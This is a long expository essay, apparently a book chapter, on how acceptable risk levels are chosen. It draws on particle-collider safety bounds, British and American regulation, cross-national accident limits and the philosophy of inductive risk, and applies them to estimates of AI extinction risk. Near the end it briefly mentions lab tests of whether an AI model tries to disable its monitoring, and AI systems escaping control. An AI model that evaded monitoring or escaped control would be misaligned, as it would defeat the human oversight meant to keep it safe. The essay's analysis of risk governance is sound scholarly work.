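The dispute over the Brookhaven collider involved all three methods, and the possible harm was extinction. Some feared that the collider would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert whatever they touched into more of the same until they had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think that the collider could not produce dangerous strangelets. As a further check, they considered the violent collisions that cosmic rays have caused for billions of years. Those collisions have not destroyed the Moon, and stars do not explode as often as they would if such collisions readily destroyed them.

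This evidence gives an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate. The true risk may well have been zero. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, proposed judging a bound by asking whether it would be right to go ahead if the true risk were exactly that high. If not, the bound alone is not reassuring enough, though the theory might still be.

The physicists had relied on professional judgment when they described their bounds as safe. They were able physicists, but judging catastrophe risk was not their speciality, and some of their judgments were plainly mistaken. The CERN paper put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million for the planned ten years of operation, and inferred that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so the bound was compatible with a high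 chance of destroying the Earth during that time. The Brookhaven committee originally used the phrase "comfortable margin" for a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths with six billion people alive.

Kent calculated 120 expected deaths by multiplying the CERN bound of 2 in 100 million by the same six billion. The leader of the CERN panel called that multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it by assuming that losing many lives is at least as bad, life for life, as losing one. That would make a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everybody at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. On this reasoning, the risk from the whole experiment is negligible only if it is far below 1.6 in 10 billion, the level at which one death is expected.

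Kent then used bootstrapping to find a limit consistent with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of waste sites to keep working on safety until the yearly risk of serious harm fell below one in a million. The figure applied to the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred. Kent assumed a typical accident would kill about five people, so the policy allowed at most five millionths of an expected death per year. Dividing that by a world population of six billion gives a limit on the yearly risk of extinction of roughly one in a million billion (10⁻¹⁵).

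That derivation leaves out people not yet born. Kent roughly estimates their number by assuming that the Earth has a billion years left, with ten billion people alive at any time, each living 100 years. That gives 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the present population, so including them makes the limit about ten million times stricter.

The same radiation policy also supports a far more lenient limit. The Board's figure described the risk to an exposed person, and applying it separately to each person on Earth makes the total number of deaths irrelevant. The CERN bound is 2 in a billion per year for each person, 500 times below the Board's one in a million.

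Officials at both laboratories discussed another standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid impact. Kent put that natural risk at around one in a billion per year. The table compares the CERN bound, expressed as a yearly risk, with all four limits.

| Source of the limit | What it assumes | Limit per year | CERN bound |
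|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation policy, person by person | Only each individual's chance of death matters | 1 in a million | 500 times below |
| Asteroid test | A new danger may be as large as a natural one | About 1 in a billion | About twice the limit |
| Radiation policy, by expected deaths | A larger toll requires a proportionally smaller chance | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times the limit |
| The same, with future people | 10¹⁷ future lives count equally | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion times the limit |

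Every row uses the same physics. The rows differ in the precedent and in the rule for extending it to a harm that no precedent covers, and neither accident records nor radiation policy can determine that rule. Kent favoured counting future people but accepted that most of the public might not. He was also unpersuaded by the asteroid test. He pointed out that everybody alive will die within about 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 people a year just because far more die naturally. People may also be able to deflect asteroids.

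Kent thought it partly fair to criticize these limits for ignoring the collider's benefits. The comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for them, because people who refused such an experiment would be giving up its scientific value too, but the stricter limits make no such allowance. The chance that a collider leads to a discovery that saves a great many future lives might easily be larger than 10⁻¹⁵, and a formal analysis would have to include it. Nobody could say how large that chance was or rule out discoveries that do great harm, and when probabilities are this small, speculation about either can decide the result.

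Kent advised agreeing on a limit before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. A **risk threshold** is a limit of this kind, stated as a probability and severity of harm above which an activity must stop or become safer. Setting one in advance still requires value judgments, but it makes it harder to choose a standard just because a favoured project meets it.

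### Could any of the three set a level for AI?

Professional judgment needs a profession with experience of the relevant failures. Risk assessors in the oil industry can draw on decades of accidents and detailed models of how equipment breaks. MIRI's former assessor points out that AI developers have had mostly benchmarks, which test what a system can do, and no earlier superintelligent machines from which to calculate a failure rate. The assessor believes any mature industry would stop work at once if it faced an estimated 5 to 10% chance of human extinction. That may be right, but it is a view about how engineers should behave under such uncertainty, and AI researchers have no shared code that would settle the question.

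Bootstrapping runs into the collider problem again, with larger numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a 5% chance of extinction were spread evenly over 50 years. Each person would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. That is ten times the level the assessor gives for a well-run refinery, but less than a third of the 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew that NASA accepts for a single crewed mission. Unlike astronauts, most people exposed to AI have not volunteered. If the refinery standard is applied to total expected deaths instead of each person's risk, it would allow only about a 1 in 80 trillion chance of extinction per year for today's eight billion people. Industrial practice is closer to this stricter reading, since assessors demand much smaller probabilities as the possible toll rises, but no industry has had to extend the scale to everyone alive.

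A borrowed limit may also be too strict for any available option to meet. The assessor very roughly expects an international ban on superintelligence to cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in safety research to cut it by a further factor of ten. Together they would reduce a 5% risk to 0.005% at best. That is still about 17 times Compton's reported limit of three in a million, so applying his limit strictly would rule out every option on the assessor's list.

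There is even less evidence about the benefits. Starr had figures for how much electricity and air travel added to people's incomes, but AI might end most disease or only make offices more productive, so it has no obvious place on his scale. Because acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit on Starr's curve, a tenfold error in estimating the benefit would lead to a thousandfold error in the acceptable risk.

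Formal analysis is the only one of the three methods that can begin without a record of similar cases. It still relies on some past data, because economists base their figures for the value of life partly on the same kind of wage evidence that Starr used for miners. The break-even risk for AI depends so heavily on that value that an analyst who reported a single acceptable risk would be choosing a value of life for everyone else.

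Formal analysis is more useful for comparing particular plans. If one plan does better than its rivals under every value of life that people seriously defend, people can agree on that plan without agreeing on a level of acceptable risk. If the ranking depends on which value is used, the analysis can at least show which disagreement causes the change.

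## How safety regulators divide the work

Safety regulators could not wait for a method that satisfied everyone, so they set levels of acceptable risk without one. Many also said that experts should estimate a risk but should not decide alone whether to accept it. Their records show how closely they followed this principle and who chose the levels in practice.

### The Red Book

In the late 1970s, American agencies were restricting one suspected cause of cancer after another, and companies accused them of bending the science to fit the rules they wanted. An industry group proposed that a central panel of scientists outside the agencies should estimate the risks. Congress asked for a study of such arrangements, and the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Lawrence McCray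 directed the study, which soon became known as the Red Book for the colour of its cover.

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps. For benzene, a chemical found in petrol and many solvents, they would run like this:

1. Hazard identification: scientists establish whether benzene can cause cancer at all.
2. Dose-response assessment: they work out how the chance of cancer rises with the amount a person breathes.
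3. Exposure assessment: they measure or estimate how many people breathe how much of it.
4. Risk characterization: they combine these results into an estimate, such as the number of extra cancers per 1,000 workers, and describe how uncertain it is.

Risk management comes afterwards. An agency chooses among a ban, an exposure limit, a warning label and no action, considering cost, feasibility and politics along with the risk estimate.

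The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their reasoning and documents, so that readers could tell scientific findings from policy. But it advised against assigning them to separate institutions. Because the science has gaps, assessors must make choices at nearly every step, such as whether to assume that a chemical that causes tumours in mice also causes them in people. Those choices affect policy, and a separate institution would still have to make them. Separation would also make it harder for managers to tell assessors which options needed estimates, and for assessors to explain how weak the evidence was. The committee preferred that agencies follow common written guidelines for the recurring choices and have outside scientists review important assessments before acting on them.

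The Red Book divides the work between two groups of people inside the government. The "risk managers", who decide whether a risk is acceptable, are agency heads and their staff. The committee had been asked how to organise federal agencies, and it said little about what role people exposed to hazards such as benzene should have.

### Bringing in the people affected

The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) gave people affected by a risk a larger role in assessing it. Agencies often had scientists summarise a risk and officials explain the summary to the public, and some very expensive analyses had failed to settle disputes. The committee traced much of the trouble, in the chapter "Judgment in the Risk Decision Process", to choices that analysts had made before they calculated anything.

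One case arose in Chester, Pennsylvania, a city of about 40,000 people, mostly African Americans on low incomes. Chester already had two oil refineries, a rubbish incinerator, several toxic waste sites and a plant for treating infectious waste. When someone proposed a plant for cleaning contaminated soil, the state environmental agency planned to estimate the extra risk from that plant alone. Residents objected that the city already had more than its share of pollution. In response, the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency agreed to study all of Chester's pollution together. Unlike the state's estimate, however accurate, that study could examine how the hazards interacted, whether people already in poor health would suffer more from a new one, and how Chester compared with richer towns nearby.

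In California, officials and residents argued over the health risks of malathion, an insecticide that the state sprayed from the air to protect a $2 billion fruit and vegetable industry from the Mediterranean fruit fly. The risk analysis assumed that the flies had recently arrived and that spraying would eliminate them. Some critics thought the flies were already breeding permanently in the state, in which case spraying would not work and biological pest control should be considered too. They also pointed out that the state had a reason to assume the flies were new arrivals, because quick spraying could reassure foreign buyers that the produce was free of flies.

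The National Academies committee gave a similar example from nuclear power. Analysts in the 1970s compared the risks of coal and nuclear stations without considering whether the country could slow the growth of electricity demand and build fewer of both. Better estimates of those risks would not have added the missing option.

The committee's remedy was to combine analysis with deliberation, meaning discussion in which officials, scientists and affected people decide together what the analysis should cover. Affected people would help define the problem, list the options and choose which harms to count. Scientists would still do the calculations, and the agency would make the decision.

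In 2005 the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation based in Geneva, published a framework that makes judging whether a risk is tolerable a separate stage. Officials and others first define the problem. Scientists then estimate the physical harm, while social scientists study what worries people about it. The next stage is to judge whether the risk is acceptable, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable. Risk managers then choose and carry out the measures. Ortwin Renn, a sociologist and the framework's main author, placed the judgment between assessment and management because it draws on both evidence and values.

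The framework also varies who takes part. For a simple, familiar risk, agency staff and the people directly involved may be enough, but where people disagree about values, the framework recommends a broad public debate. However, someone, usually the agency, must first decide how contested a risk is. If officials mistake a dispute about values for a technical one, they may never hold the debate that would have revealed the mistake.

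### Sizewell and tolerable risk

British officials were more explicit that the acceptable level of risk was a matter for the public. In the 1980s, Sir Frank Layfield conducted a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast. He concluded that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", but that people had too little information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, to publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

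HSE answered in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*. HSE later recalled that, until then, people had tended to leave questions about the extent of industrial risks to experts. Many experts thought the figures were too difficult for the public, or that most people wanted to hear there was no risk and that discussion would only provoke objections. HSE invited comments on the document and published all of them in November 1988. Michael Barnes, a barrister, then examined the guidelines at another public inquiry, into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset. HSE issued a revised version in 1992.

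HSE defines a tolerable risk as one to keep under review and reduce further where possible. It reserved "acceptable" for a risk that people will take more or less as it is, a narrower meaning than Fischhoff's. The 1992 version gives four main figures for the risk to one person.

| Yearly risk of death | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should tolerate for much of their working lives |
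| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should tolerate from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1 million | The level below which a risk is broadly acceptable and the regulator need not ask for improvements |

HSE set the workers' limit at 1 in 1,000, based on the most dangerous ordinary jobs in Britain. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. HSE thought the limit should clearly be at least ten times stricter for the public, who had not chosen the risk. The result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE gave no calculation for the factor of ten, and Starr's data on voluntary and involuntary risks had suggested a factor of 1,000.

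The benchmark for new nuclear stations came from the Hinkley Point inquiry, where Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted it for new nuclear plants but kept 1 in 10,000 as the ceiling for industry in general. It rejected his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant, because an operator could change the average by including temporary staff or people who never went near radiation. Public examination therefore made one limit ten times stricter, although the lawyer running the inquiry proposed it.

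Most of the regulator's work concerns risks between intolerable and broadly acceptable. The operator must reduce these risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The law requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The closer the risk is to the upper limit, the more the operator must spend for the same reduction. Suppose a new cooling system would prevent harm worth £1 million and cost £3 million. An inspector might insist on it at a plant just below the limit but not at one with a risk already close to 1 in a million. HSE's main text sets no ratio of cost to benefit that counts as grossly disproportionate, so inspectors and operators settle much of the acceptance decision plant by plant.

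*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal view by Holmes, who worked at HSE, describes three kinds of rule that regulators use. An equity rule guarantees everyone a certain level of protection whatever the cost. A utility rule compares the cost of each precaution with its benefit, and a technology rule demands the best available equipment. Each can give odd results by itself. For example, a strict technology rule might require a furniture workshop to be as clean as a drug factory. The British system combines all three. Equity governs the upper limit on risk, and cost matters more below that limit. This is a sensible compromise, but it is still a moral position, because it forbids some risks to individuals even when everyone else would benefit enormously.

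### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on each person's risk does not determine how often a country should tolerate a disaster, so HSE looked at two dangers that Britain already lived with. After safety improvements, the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The builders of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the yearly chance of water coming over the top below 1 in 1,000. HSE inferred that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the most that people would tolerate for a major disaster, and that they might reasonably demand a lower chance where they had a choice, as with nuclear power.

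The 1988 version had also suggested that a risk of one considerable accident in 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. In 1992, HSE no longer thought it could say how many reactors would be too many, because the answer depended on the risks of future designs, the benefits society saw in nuclear power and the drawbacks of alternatives such as fossil fuels. HSE had found that it could not set the overall level of risk without making the larger choice about energy.

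HSE wrote that final judgments about tolerability "are not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who have to bear the risks. It concluded that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the dangers. HSE's own job was to describe the risks, propose limits and enforce them.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the system to all the industries HSE regulated. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site was intolerable if its chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure again came from Canvey Island. Parliament had discussed the studies of the site, and ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after the improvements. An advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods, and HSE then used it for major sites generally. Elected politicians had therefore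 accepted the risk from one group of existing plants, but officials turned that judgment into a national standard.

By then, HSE, much like the Red Book committee, had also found the line between risk assessment and risk management very hard to draw, because each round of decisions raises new questions for the assessors. It added that its limits on risk to individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, both far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. Public concern and the duty to make reasonable improvements usually had more effect than the limits did.

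### Two American decisions

In a 1980 case about benzene, the US Supreme Court considered how large a workplace risk must be to justify a rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had good evidence that high exposures caused leukaemia, but it had not estimated how many cases the lower limit would prevent. Its policy was to assume that no exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was safe and to set the lowest limit industry could achieve.

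The court struck down the new limit by five votes to four, but no single opinion had majority support. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the main opinion, reasoned that Congress had asked for safe workplaces, which need not be free of all risk. OSHA therefore had to show that the existing exposure posed a significant risk before it could tighten the rule. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left the agency to choose a threshold between them, largely on policy grounds.

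Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He thought the Constitution required Congress itself to decide whether to accept some deaths because preventing them would cost too much, and that Congress had instead left that choice to an agency. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that Stevens had invented a requirement the law did not contain, and that it would stop the agency from protecting workers when scientists could not yet measure the danger. No majority of the justices agreed on what Congress had decided, or on whether it had made a decision at all.

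OSHA later produced a numerical estimate and issued the same limit of one part per million again in 1987. It also came to treat a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life as clearly significant, adopting a figure that a judge's opinion had used as an illustration. The British ceiling for workers is 1 in 1,000 per year, which adds up to about 1 in 23 over 45 years. OSHA uses its figure to decide when a rule is justified, while HSE uses its figure to decide when work must stop. Someone who copied "1 in 1,000" from one country to the other without checking the period would be wrong by a factor of more than 40.

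The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals more deliberately. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, critics asked the Commission to say how safe was safe enough. It held workshops, published a proposal for comment, tried out a version from 1983 and adopted the final policy in 1986. The policy's broad aims are that nobody living near a reactor should bear a significant additional risk, and that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity.

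The Commission defined "significant" numerically by comparing the risks from a reactor with the other risks people face. For people within a mile of a reactor, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If that background risk is about 5 in 10,000 a year, the goal is 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the reactor should be at most 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

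The five commissioners, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, chose the 0.1% share. No measurement could have shown that it was right and that 1% or 0.01% was wrong. Because the goal is a fraction of the background risk, it would also loosen if Americans began to die more often in car crashes or falls, even if reactors stayed the same. The trial version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, which made the goal easier to meet than a shorter distance would have, because people farther away face less danger.

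### An accident that kills 1,000 people

Regulators in different countries have set very different limits for large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes its widest contrast from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Sandia National Laboratories that also recommends its own limits. The table gives the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths.

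| Limit | Hazard | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | Transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Recommended for US railways | Hazardous cargo, including natural gas | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Swiss | Fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

The British limits are 100,000 times looser than the Swiss ones. British officials would call a risk of 1 in a million acceptable, yet it is 1,000 times higher than the level Swiss officials would call unacceptable. The difference in hazard between a chemical lorry and a chemical plant is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

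Much of the gap may come from how the limits scale with the number of deaths. Under the American recommendation, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times less likely. *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 review, found European practice converging on a steeper rule, under which such an accident must be 100 times less likely. Both rules start from a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident with one death. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the American rule allows a yearly chance of 1 in a million and the European rule allows 1 in a billion, which is also the Swiss limit.

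Choosing between those rules means judging whether 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents, and if so by how much. Engineers cannot make that judgment from the failure rates of valves and tanks. The gap between the rules grows with the number of deaths in a disaster, and would reach a factor of eight billion if they were extended to the death of all eight billion people alive. HSE warned against extending its own criterion even to burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

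Differences in measurement can also widen the gap. The Federal Railroad Administration study describes a Dutch method that expresses transport risk per kilometre, and recommends adding up the risk along the whole route instead. On a route of 1,000 kilometres, a chance of 1 in a billion per kilometre comes to 1 in a million overall. If one regulator used the total and another used the figure per kilometre, they could appear to disagree by a factor of 1,000 while tolerating the same danger.

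Regulators may use the same number in different ways. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency found broad agreement in Europe that an individual's risk of death from a hazardous site should be below 1 in a million a year. In the Netherlands, this is a legal ceiling for places such as homes, schools and hospitals. In Britain, the regulator usually stops asking for improvements at this level, and the ceiling is 100 times higher. British operators also have a duty to reduce risk, which can bring their plants far below the ceiling, so these plants are not necessarily 100 times more dangerous than Dutch ones. Finnish officials were drafting guidance that relied less on probability. It would require an operator to plan for every conceivable accident unless the operator could show that it would always prevent that accident.

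Nothing in the surveys suggests that the Swiss public is more cautious than the British by anything like a factor of 100,000, or that anyone asked either public what limit it wanted. The consultancy DNV's *Harmonised risk criteria* argues that the variety of national limits restricts the movement of dangerous goods arbitrarily and has no consistent effect on safety. DNV was concerned with trade efficiency, but the criticism applies more widely. If technical committees chose different scaling rules and units, the resulting limits may have little to do with what each country's citizens value.

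### Who chose the numbers

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk while companies must show that they meet it. The limits can differ between countries. According to the paper, the limit on the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 in the United States and 1 in 100,000 in France.

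Koessler and colleagues reviewed risk limits in several industries and concluded that most regulators appear to have copied them from other industries or countries. Few had compared costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators had, but they took their ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, partly because aviation had good statistics. The study for American railways adapted its limits from a private standards body's code for natural gas facilities. It acknowledged that every way of choosing a limit involves subjective factors, and said the process should ideally include technical justification and agreement among regulatory agencies, but did not mention agreement by people living beside the track.

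Copying a limit from another industry has the weakness of assuming that a risk is acceptable because people have accepted it, but it also has some practical advantages. It is quick, it treats similar hazards alike, and a company can't easily claim that the regulator invented a number to punish it. The limit may even have had public support where it began, but by the time it reaches a third industry, few people may remember who agreed to it or what benefits it was meant to secure.

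Some countries give outsiders or elected politicians a larger role in these decisions. France involves local residents in deciding on safety plans around hazardous sites, which can include compulsory purchase of homes. The Dutch government put its risk limits into a formal decree in 2004. Under Switzerland's *Ordinance of 27 February 1991 on Protection against Major Accidents*, the enforcement authority instead judges whether a site's risk is acceptable. The more the need for protection outweighs the public and private interests in running the site, the lower the chance of an accident the authority must require, so the law openly gives an official the task of weighing values.

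Britain's arrangement lies between these. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, had members representing employers, workers, local authorities and the public, but the law barred it from instructing HSE about any particular licence. The working group behind the 1992 guidelines included HSE officials, radiation and software specialists, an Oxford psychologist and the chairman of an industrial gas company, but nobody named as a representative of people who lived near a reactor. HSE published a draft of its wider guidelines for discussion in 1999 and received more than 150 responses, many of which combined the views of several interested parties. Most comments were favourable.

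Regulators' own statements therefore support the claim that expertise in estimating a risk gives no special authority to accept it. HSE said so directly, and Stevens treated the choice of a significant level as policy. Regulators' practice gives weaker support to the claim that the public should choose. Officials can reply that voters elect and can replace the legislators who write the laws, and that people can read and challenge a published limit, which nobody could do with Compton's. These are real forms of accountability, but neither involves asking the people at risk.

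Consultation can lag behind the decision it is supposed to inform, as it did at Sizewell. Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of nuclear risk, but the government approved the power station in March 1987, and HSE didn't publish its first guidelines for discussion until February 1988.

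## Value judgments inside the estimate

When regulators publish a limit on risk, anyone can read it and object. The estimate they compare with the limit tends to get less scrutiny because it looks like a finding. If scientists need value judgments to produce the estimate, they make part of the acceptance decision before any official or member of the public sees a number.

### How sure is sure enough?

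The best-known argument that scientists need to make value judgments is in the philosopher Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of some poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

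Philosophers call this problem **inductive risk**, which is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific claim, along with the harm either error would do.

The worse a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, the stronger the evidence needed to call a system safe. Suppose an inspector must label a system safe or dangerous, and missing a danger is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 99p for the safe label and 1 − p for the dangerous label. The safe label is better only when 99p is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 1%.

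The cutoff rises to 10% if missing a danger is only nine times as bad as a false alarm, and falls to 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad. Two inspectors who both put the probability at 5% could therefore give the system opposite labels, and a reader who saw only the word "safe" would not know which cutoff the inspector had used. This is the same kind of calculation as deciding whether to accept a gamble, but here it determines what a scientist reports as a fact.

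Rudner thought it would be instructive to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the claim that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether anyone had consciously considered the question. He wrote this six years before Buck published Compton's supposed answer.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. A doctor will want to be almost certain the batch is clean before injecting a child, while a vet might settle for less before injecting a pet monkey. A single verdict of safe or unsafe may therefore serve one of them badly. If the laboratory applied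 the doctor's standard to both, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey would have the laboratory report the probability that the batch is clean and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do. The Red Book later asked agencies to separate estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it in much the same way.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, which requires a value judgment, as accepting any hypothesis does. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than hypotheses about vaccines. He admitted that his own view had serious difficulties, which "may be fatal" to it. For example, nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations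 as laws without giving them a probability. But he did not think these difficulties could save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey seems right about private belief. A person can be 5% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence. But publishing an estimate requires someone to decide when to stop collecting evidence and what to do with doubtful data. They may also have to fit the answer into fixed categories. If a government form offers only "below 1%", "1 to 10%" and "above 10%", an adviser who is unsure which of two boxes to tick has to consider which mistake would be worse. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument. She still defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the format in which they must report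 their results.

### Choices of method and data

Rudner and Jeffrey argued about the end of an investigation, when a scientist announces a result. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas found the same problem in the earlier stages. Her examples come from tests of whether dioxins, a group of toxic industrial by-products, cause cancer in rats.

Toxicologists compare tumour rates in rats that received dioxin with rates in rats that did not, and count only differences too large to attribute to chance. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to rules that cost industry money unnecessarily, and missed effects to rules that leave people exposed. Only a larger or better experiment reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

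Some choices arise only when the data come in. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a rat study of dioxin that regulators relied on for years. A pathologist re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so again at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three readings of the same slides produced different tumour counts. The seven could not agree on how to classify some abnormalities, so they voted, and they called four votes out of seven a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

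Hiding which rats had received dioxin could not fully prevent bias as it normally would, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the liver and most of the borderline slides came from those rats. A pathologist who called every doubtful growth harmless would make dioxin look safer than one who called them all malignant.

Jeffrey's proposal is harder to follow at this stage. A pathologist could write "40% likely to be malignant" on a slide, and a statistician could carry that figure through to the final result. But a large study involves many such choices, the researchers may not notice most of them, and the official who receives the final probability cannot undo them.

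A good objection to letting values into the estimate is that caution can be counted twice. Suppose an assessor thinks a danger has a probability of 0.5% but reports 1.5% to be on the safe side. An official with a 1% cutoff will reject the system, even though that cutoff already treats a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Tripling the estimate has the same effect as treating a missed danger as 299 times as bad, which the official never agreed to. It is therefore better to keep deliberate caution for the decision. This still doesn't settle how a pathologist should classify a slide that could go either way.

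In Douglas's account, values help to decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of error, but they do not count as evidence themselves. For example, a company's wish to sell a product is no reason to think that the product is safe.

### Is AI extinction a scientific question?

Some questions about risk would stay open even if every scientist had the same values. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) used the term **trans-science** for factual questions that science can ask but cannot answer. He wanted to know whether a yearly radiation dose close to the official limit would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. A direct experiment would need about eight billion mice for a result at the usual 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

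His other main example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can list the ways parts might fail, combine the failure rates and arrive at something like 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. They cannot check this estimate without running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and they cannot prove that the list of failures is complete. Weinberg also included the behaviour of particular individuals, which varies too much to predict reliably, and questions about what is worth valuing.

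The probability that AI will cause human extinction has all of these features. Nobody can run the experiment many times, the list of ways it might happen is incomplete, and much depends on what a few company heads and political leaders do. People also have to decide whether permanent loss of control is as bad as extinction.

A letter in reply, printed in the journal *Minerva* under the same title, *Science and Trans-Science*, distinguished questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. AI raises both kinds. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, trace the uncertainty to several causes. There is little historical data, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Companies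 could give researchers more access, and better tools may help people understand trained systems, but there will never be a record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate.

Weinberg used reactors to separate the two kinds of question. Experts agreed about what would happen if every safety rod failed at the moment the turbine tripped, but they disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together. Similarly, a laboratory can test whether a particular AI model tries to disable its monitoring in a particular set-up, but no test can rule out that some future model will succeed in doing so.

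Engineering can sometimes make an unanswerable question matter less. Experts could not settle how much harm very low doses of radiation did, but engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original rules allowed, so the dispute mattered much less. Touzet and colleagues hope that AI systems with provable safety properties could do something similar, though few such proofs exist for current systems.

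Even if the overall probability is trans-scientific, people still have to estimate it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment in public life, compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch. People managing risks often have to make decisions using imprecise and disputed probabilities.

### What an AI estimate includes

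A figure for the chance of AI catastrophe depends on several decisions that come before any forecasting.

**What counts as a catastrophe.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. Other definitions are far broader and include large financial losses.

The size of the risk depends on the period it covers. A 10% risk in every five-year period would come to 79% over 75 years. This assumes the risk is spread evenly, but most of the danger might come in the few years when AI systems first become able to escape control.

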